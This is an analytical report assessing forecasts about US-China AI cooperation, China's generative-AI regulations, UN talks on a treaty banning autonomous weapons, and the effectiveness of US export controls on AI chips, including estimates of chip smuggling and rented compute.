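The Interim Measures for generative AI came into force on 15 August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", use training data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. Trump was right that China has no scheme for paying authors, but wrong if he meant that Chinese developers may legally use any material they like. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and registration. For the assessment, a technical standard issued in February 2024 requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least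 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but, under these rules, could not open it to the general public until 31 August, after the regulator had approved it. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

The regulator also made concessions to the industry. Its April 2023 draft required output to be "true and accurate" and gave companies three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content. The final text instead calls for effective measures to improve accuracy and drops the three-month deadline. It also exempts research and development that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China.

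That exemption matters for claims about a race because it lets a Chinese company train a model of any size or capability and keep it in its own laboratory without passing the content tests. The measures delay chatbot releases and make developers spend money on filtering that they might have spent on research, but they don't limit training compute or require training to stop at any level of hacking or biological skill.

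China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since 1 September 2025. Each item must carry one label that people can notice and another in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata label and warn users about material that appears to be synthetic. These rules place a heavy burden on social media companies, but a developer could comply fully and still train an extremely dangerous model.

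The rules of 2026 go a little further. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January, mentions AI for the first time. One article commits the state both to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks and to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure. Draft rules from December 2025 would require providers of chatbots that imitate a human personality to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over when a user talks about suicide. Thorbecke cites a report in which Concordia AI, a Beijing research group, found that official concern had shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do, as companies began selling agents.

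Concordia also found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results alongside at least one release over the past year. Chinese law specifies exactly how often a chatbot must refuse a question, but it evidently leaves companies to decide whether to tell the public about more serious dangers.

The broad claim that China would not restrain its AI industry has been false since at least 2022. The restraint should not have been a surprise, because regulators had stopped the share listing of Ant Group, the payments company, in November 2020 and limited under-18s to about three hours of online games a week the following August. A government willing to do that to its most profitable technology companies will also restrict AI companies when it sees a reason. So far the main reasons have been political control, fraud and social order. The narrower claim, that China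 would not legally limit the development of frontier models, has held.

### From Bletchley to Lima

At the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, China signed a declaration with the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries. The signatories wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to work together on the risks, but they did not agree to any limits. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, backed testing new models before release.

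Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest result and noted that the two governments described it differently. The White House wrote that the talks would address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety, while the Chinese statement listed AI with counter-narcotics and other issues on which the governments should cooperate. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but according to Thorbecke, official engagement on AI safety then stopped for two years.

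The leaders themselves made one more commitment in that time. At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written summary. This commitment on a grave subject is narrow, as it does not restrict the training of any model. The leaders also set up no way to check it. The United States gave nothing up, because it had already adopted the same policy for its own weapons in 2022. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* noted in 2026 that little further cooperation had followed.

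### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to a new dialogue between their governments on AI. Xinhua confirmed the agreement a few days after the visit in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Four months later, Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything.

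The talks took place in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, which overlooks their earlier talks in Geneva. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), however, Trump told the United Nations that week that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the day of the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and called for AI that is "always under human control".

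*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That night the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council published nearly the same words the next day, though its text has "AI" where the American one has "SI" and promises the next exchange "in November" rather than "by November". The paper's claim was still correct, since two matching announcements are not a treaty, but a claim that the governments could agree on nothing would have been disproved within hours.

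Neither announcement defines an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) observed that it was unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel, or what one side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments were still developing the channel on 12 November and also planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models. Five days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

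### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The strongest written evidence on AI is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua does not present this as an agreement between the two men.

All stronger claims come from news reports and later statements by American officials. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

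Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The evidence for that agreement is his word, and even his account leaves its scope uncertain. He spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), and the first phrase covers many decisions that the second does not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

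In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two countries had also disagreed in February 2025, when China signed the closing statement of the Paris AI summit and the United States and Britain refused to.

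The evidence does not show that China is eager for limits. Xi had promoted a world body to govern AI at the previous year's Asia-Pacific summit and offered China as an alternative to America, as Reuters reported in *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. China launched the organisation in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes it as a way for developing countries to share AI so that a few American companies do not dominate the technology. A government can want such a body for influence without intending to let anyone inspect its data centres. Xi's main requests in September also included looser American controls on chip sales.

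### Whether talk is cheap

A sceptic can accept this whole history and still argue that China has given up nothing. It has signed a declaration that imposes no duties, affirmed a nuclear policy that nobody can check and joined a dialogue that either side can abandon. Some of these steps have benefited China, because it looks responsible while its companies keep training models. The Geneva talks lapsed after one meeting, and the new ones could lapse too.

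Sceptics can also point to China's record of domestic enforcement. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Local officials now see AI companies and data centres as sources of growth and prestige, and might protect them too. China's civil nuclear industry is a more hopeful precedent, because international inspectors work there even though the Chinese regulators alongside them are not independent of the Party.

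This is a good argument against relying on China's promises, and it explains why most serious proposals for a deal include a way to verify compliance. But it does not support the claim that China would refuse even to talk.

Talks can still help. Thorbecke wants each side to see enough of what the other fears, and of what it is doing about it, that suspicion stops being an excuse to race, though she does not expect trust or a sweeping accord. She quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks leaders without that information "will understandably assume the worst". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. The incident channel would be a test of whether the talks mean anything. A government that admitted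 to a rival that its own model had escaped would embarrass itself and reveal something about what the model can do, so sending such a warning would show some commitment to cooperation. Neither government had publicly reported sending one by early December.

### Scoring the claims

The claim that China would never agree to limits can mean anything from China refusing to meet to China refusing inspections, so the table scores three versions separately. Those three versions and the two claims about domestic rules have no single author.

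| Claim | Speaker and date | What it concerns | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the US will hold no talks on AI risk | No single speaker | Adoption | Failed |
| They will make no shared commitment | No single speaker | Adoption | Failed |
| They will accept no binding, verified limit | No single speaker | Adoption | Held |
| Chinese commitments on autonomous weapons would likely be empty | National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | Compliance | Still open |
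| China and Russia will never stop | Petre, spring 2023 | Adoption | Still open |
| Adversaries will not stop if America does | Sherman, May 2023 | Adoption | Still open |
| The Chinese won't pause | Bessent, September 2026 | Adoption | Still open |
| China will not restrain its AI industry | No single speaker | Adoption | Failed |
| China will not legally limit frontier training | No single speaker | Adoption | Held |

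The texts from Bletchley and Lima show that the claim of "no shared commitment" was wrong. This conclusion does not depend on the military understanding from Shenzhen, which would be weak evidence on its own.

Sherman's claim applies only if America stops, which it hasn't done. Bessent gave no time frame for his, which was three months old in December. China had not paused by then, so he has been right so far, but a claim that Beijing would refuse a mutual pause can be proved wrong only if somebody proposes one. He also did more than most people to test the wider pessimism about China, by proposing the incident channel in New York less than two weeks after ruling out a pause.

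Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce are still to be settled there.

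## A treaty on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013, longer than they have discussed any other binding agreement on AI. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, according to the UN guidance cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A drone qualifies if it flies to an area, picks out a vehicle and attacks it without further orders, but not if a soldier steers it by video and fires by hand. Many warships carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person would react too slowly, and few governments want a treaty that bans those.

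The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Members have still managed to ban things this way. In 1995 they prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons had come into wide use. But the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). (A protocol from 2003 deals with clearing up unexploded munitions after a war.)

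### Claims that a ban was out of reach

In April 2013 a group of charities launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. The same month, the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman published a paper subtitled "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can". They expected automation to arrive in small steps, which would make it hard to say when a weapon had become autonomous. In a December 2012 article they had also predicted that limits would appeal to countries that rarely fight but would get little support from the states whose practice matters most.

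In 2015, after thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban, Evan Ackerman replied in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that even a ban ratified by many nations would not stop people from building armed autonomous robots. The same year, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that armies were already using autonomous weapons and that a successful ban was unlikely.

Governments mostly avoided the word "impossible". Britain said in 2015 that it saw no need for a prohibition because the existing laws of war were sufficient, which was an objection to the treaty rather than a forecast. Russia came closer in 2017, when it argued that an essential obstacle was the difficulty of separating military from civilian systems built on the same technology. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI doubted that China and Russia would keep their word. It also considered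 arms control for AI weapons technically unverifiable at that time, but recommended research into ways to verify it.

### The 2026 target

On 5 October 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on governments to start negotiating a binding instrument and finish by 2026, as Computer Weekly reported. The Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), published by ABC News, describes 2026 as the deadline only for launching negotiations, but governments missed that deadline too.

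Guterres and Spoljaric called for a treaty but did not predict one, so the missed target doesn't belong in the comparison group. The target still shows what the main advocates considered worth attempting in three years, and negotiations had not opened when that period was nearly over.

### Thirteen years of mandates

The members first held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group can do only what its mandate allows, so diplomats argue over the mandate's exact wording.

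In December 2021 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told its Group of Governmental Experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Two years later they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Some governments were impatient with this pace. In 2023 Argentina, the Philippines and 12 others submitted a complete draft treaty, which appears as "Protocol VI" in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

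The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised after each round. The December 2025 version defines an autonomous weapon in much the same words as the UN guidance. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) calls the agreement on this wording provisional, because no part would have consensus until the whole text did. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus, as its chair later told a United Nations committee. The 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). To reach consensus, the group accepted a less substantial report, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls heavily watered down.

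The UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year from 2023. Its First Committee, where every member state has a seat, votes first, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. The committee passed the first resolution on 1 November 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
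|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – |

Belarus, North Korea and Russia cast the three votes against the December 2024 resolution, according to a United Nations press release. The resolution set up a new forum for discussing autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024). The 2025 resolution urged the expert group to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiations" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The full Assembly's vote count for December 2025 is from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the committee's 2026 count is from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

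Support for these resolutions was overwhelming from the start and has barely changed since. But the resolutions are not binding, and a state can vote for one without being ready to accept a treaty. The number of governments that said they were ready to negotiate a treaty is a better measure. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70. Of these, 66 were members of the convention, just over half of its membership.

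### The review conference of November 2026

The members hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that Guterres asked in a video message for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". A group led by Ireland had proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). During the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

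Løvold gives the most detailed account of what followed. He writes for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, and some of what he reports from the closed meetings is hearsay. But the Associated Press and Jurist describe the same outcome and opponents.

Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority nevertheless supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the proposal's main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room understood. The majority then gave up the word "protocol" and offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

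At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase Guterres had asked for had been removed.

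The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and the members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". That is true to a small extent, because the group's task has grown since 2021 from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" to the instrument itself. But Russia and the United States can still veto a binding version in 2028, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

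### Which obstacle stopped it

The obstacle was political, and it was decisive because the conference required consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia said existing law already covers these weapons and also objected on procedural grounds. Jurist doesn't report either government arguing that a treaty would be impossible to define or police. The 128 states had agreed on a definition ten weeks earlier, so the technical difficulty that Anderson and Waxman emphasised in 2013 did not stop the conference.

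A two-thirds voting rule would probably have changed the result in Geneva. Two thirds of the 128 members is 86, so the 98 states on the campaigners' list could have opened negotiations if all of them are members and had voted as they spoke. But the rule would not have changed what Russia and the United States were willing to accept, and both could have stayed out, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Changing the rule would therefore let the majority write a treaty, but would do little to make it cover the countries with the most advanced weapons.

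### The landmine route

Governments have twice given up on this convention and made a treaty elsewhere, which gives supporters of a ban a good reply to anyone who infers from the Geneva talks that a treaty is impossible. In May 1996 the convention's members could agree only to tighten their rules on landmines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed in December 1997. In November 2006 the convention's members failed to agree on negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway began a separate process, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

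A prediction in 1996 that a consensus forum would not ban landmines was correct, but a prediction that there would be no landmine ban at all was wrong within two years. Similarly, countries could agree to ban autonomous weapons elsewhere even if a consensus forum does not.

Nobody had taken that route for autonomous weapons by the time the Geneva conference ended. Russia can't veto talks in the General Assembly's forum, but the forum is only for discussion. Løvold concluded on 21 November that states serious about protecting people "will now have to pursue" protections against AI weapons "elsewhere", but he named no government that had begun to do so.

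Both treaties are also limited as precedents. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because they were worried about Russia. Campaigners answer that a ban can discredit a weapon even among countries that never sign, and point to the collapse of the legal trade in mines. That may be harder to repeat with autonomous weapons, because several armies now expect autonomy to be central to how they fight, whereas military planners could regard mines as useful but replaceable. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike targets independently had already been deployed in some conflict zones, so a ban would no longer be purely preventive.

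### Why verification remains untested

The doubts about verification are serious. An inspector can count landmines and watch a government destroy them, but whether a drone is autonomous may depend on its software, which the owner can change after the inspection. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, proposed a partial answer in 2013. Each weapon would keep a tamper-proof record of every attack, including the human decision behind it, which its owner could show to investigators if someone alleged a violation. Such records would do little to stop a government from keeping a hidden autonomous mode for a major war.

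Nobody knows how well such a scheme would work because there is no treaty to verify. The long deadlock is therefore not evidence that a ban would be unverifiable.

Governments also sometimes adopt bans without a way to verify compliance. Neither the protocol on blinding lasers nor the Biological Weapons Convention has inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining the convention, which opened for signature in 1972. The lack of verification is therefore a strong reason to worry about compliance, but a weaker reason to predict that states will refuse to sign.

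### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Speaker and date | What it concerns | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits will have little traction with the states that matter most | Anderson and Waxman, December 2012 | Adoption | Held so far |
| A ban won't work | Anderson and Waxman, April 2013 | Effect | Still open |
| Even a widely ratified ban won't stop people building these weapons | Ackerman, July 2015 | Compliance | Still open |
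| A successful ban is unlikely | Crootof, 2015 | Adoption and effect | Held so far on adoption |
| Nobody can currently verify arms control for AI weapons | National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | Compliance | Untested |
| States cannot agree on a definition | No single speaker | Adoption | Failed |
| There will be no binding treaty by the end of 2026 | No single speaker | Adoption | Held, with under four weeks left |

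The best forecast here is also the oldest. Anderson and Waxman said which states would hold out, and in November 2026 two of the most important did. Their forecast deserves more credit than a simple prediction that there would be no treaty, because they also expected limits to be popular among other states, as the votes in New York confirmed.

The claim that governments could not agree on a definition has failed, but they have agreed only on wording, which is easier than agreeing on which weapons it covers. A government that expects no binding rules to follow also has little reason to fight over the wording. If negotiators ever attach a prohibition to the definition, the argument over naval guns and half-automated drones will start again.

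The verdicts on adoption could change in 2028, when the expert group's mandate ends, or sooner if a government invites others to negotiate a treaty outside the UN process, as Canada did for landmines in 1996.

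## Export controls on AI chips

An export control, unlike a treaty, needs only one government to adopt it. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, aimed mainly at China. The chip rule applied to processors that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. It covered Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, and its successor, the H100. Officials would normally refuse a licence to ship them to China.

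The machine rules targeted Chinese factories that made processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, or advanced memory chips. (Nanometre labels name successive generations of chipmaking, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.) American suppliers needed a licence to equip these factories, and American engineers needed one to work in them. The Diplomat's *Bargaining Chips* explained that December that the controls also applied American law to foreign goods that depended on American tools or software, which stopped TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers.

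American companies make many of the machines in a chip factory, but not the lithography machines that print the circuit patterns. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government had kept those out of China since 2019. ASML and Japan's Nikon make the next-best kind, deep ultraviolet machines, and Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in several other tools. A factory can reach about 7 nanometres with deep ultraviolet machines by printing each layer several times, but this costs more and spoils more chips. If the Netherlands and Japan had kept selling, China could have bought most of what the Americans withheld.

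### The Dutch and the Japanese

The Diplomat reported that Washington had tried for months to win over its allies without success. It judged that without countries such as the Netherlands and Japan the controls were "unlikely to succeed in the long run". This claim concerns whether the controls would work without the allies and leaves open whether the allies would join. Flat statements that they would refuse were mostly unattributed. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, was more careful, saying in November 2022 that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one for one.

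In late January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands reached a deal with the United States, though none of the three governments published its terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment on 23 July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines on 1 September. The prediction that the allies would not join was therefore wrong within four months of the US controls of October 2022. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, was right that the Netherlands would not simply copy the US rules, since each country wrote its own list and neither list named China.

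The allied rules took effect nine to eleven months after the American ones. Chinese factories stocked up on chipmaking machines in the meantime, and kept buying the models that the rules still allowed afterwards. In 2024, China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales.

### Smuggled chips

The Washington think tank CNAS forecast in October 2023 that smugglers could get thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year if they tried. CNAS (2025) later estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates about 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. The 2023 forecast was probably too low, and people had good reason to doubt that the US government could enforce its rules.

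Newer chips are faster than older ones, so Epoch AI also counts in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. It estimates that a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers reached that figure by combining two estimates, one from the export side of the trade and one from the Chinese side. For the first, they added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 280,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of the traffic, though they thought anything from 10% to 80% was plausible. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of black-market dealers (38 to 150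 in 2024) by the chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers. This gave 700,000.

The detection rate matters a great deal, and the researchers chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates are similar, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the same CNAS figure to 2025.

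Trade records offer a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted chips to China through university purchases and third countries. *No Red Flags*, by the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), gives the highest recent figure, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s.

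The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to establish what happened to chips, even in huge quantities. By November 2025 the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves some 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

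On 8 December 2026 the US Justice Department charged a Chinese executive who, it alleges, financed purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that this appeared to be the first time US law enforcement had officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. The charges extend a March case about $2.5 billion of diverted servers (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). No court has yet ruled on the charges. Epoch AI had treated that case and Megaspeed as separate entries, the two largest on its list. If some servers belong to both cases, Epoch AI's export-side estimate is too high.

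Official confidence that the rules were working held up less well than the warnings. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Huang was lobbying at the time to sell more chips to China.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres outside China. The rules generally allowed this until November 2026, so the practice is not evidence of whether companies complied. It is relevant to whether the controls worked, because a developer can train a model just as well on rented chips as on its own.

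Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents from them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the figure between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper number is a ceiling, based on what American cloud companies had left after serving American AI developers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that the US government could not learn more without making providers identify their customers. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

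The Commerce Department tried to close the gap on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will give "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several sites if those sites work as one. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter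 files reports.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems in online shops and on social media. This exemption may cause problems because an outsider will struggle to tell whether a rented chip is ranking videos or training a language model. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so it is too early to judge the rule.

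### Chips made in China

In 2023, two chief executives whose companies stood to lose sales under export controls predicted that China would build what it could not buy. Peter Wennink of ASML told Bloomberg in January that if Chinese companies could not get chipmaking machines, "they will develop them themselves". In May, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Financial Times that if China could not buy from the United States, "they'll just build it themselves".

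Wennink added that it would take time but gave no date, so his claim is very hard to disprove. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI doesn't expect a usable Chinese EUV machine until after 2030.

Huang's claim is easier to measure. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, its output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% given the uncertainty in the estimates.

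The estimate rests on memory. An AI chip needs a fast, stacked kind called high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies have only begun to produce in quantity. The researchers listed each source of memory open to Huawei and worked out how many chips it could support. Some 750,000 chips use a slower substitute, 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 use newly smuggled stock. On Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. (These comparisons are on paper. Nvidia's better software probably widens the gap in practice, while Huawei partly compensates by wiring more chips together.)

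Huawei relied on foreign manufacturers for its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C. A teardown found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the speed gap between the best Chinese and Western chips shrank from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold with the 910C. Nvidia's comparable chip is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's 2026 chip, which relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The two comparisons use different kinds of arithmetic, but some of the earlier progress clearly depended on TSMC's manufacturing in Taiwan.

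The amount of compute matters more for AI development than who makes the chips, but people who think the controls backfired often cite market share. In May 2025 Huang called the controls "a failure" because Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had roughly halved. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) reports that analysts now expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of that market, and *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes Nvidia's retreat. But a domestic industry can win 90% of a market that shuts out its rivals without making many chips.

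Some supporters of the controls made the opposite mistake. The analysis firm TechInsights found a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC in July 2022, before the controls existed, so the idea that Chinese factories could not get past 14 nanometres without EUV machines was already out of date. In September 2023, weeks after Huawei launched a phone with another 7-nanometre SMIC chip, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress that she had no evidence China could make such chips "at scale". IFP, a think tank that opposed selling better Nvidia chips to China, made the stronger claim that Chinese companies "cannot produce AI chips at scale". That is still defensible if scale means enough to meet demand, but Epoch AI's figures include about a million of Huawei's newest chips in 2026, which most people would call production at scale.

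### China's share of compute and the lag of its models

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The institute estimated how many leading chips each manufacturer had sold, then used company accounts and analysts' reports to divide them among buyers. That figure excludes smuggled and rented chips. The median estimate for smuggling is about 3% of the world total, which would bring China's share to 8%, and the top of the range would bring it to only about 12%. A separate estimate, based on customs records and including chips made in China, puts China's share since 2022 at about 10%, against 72% for the United States (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*).

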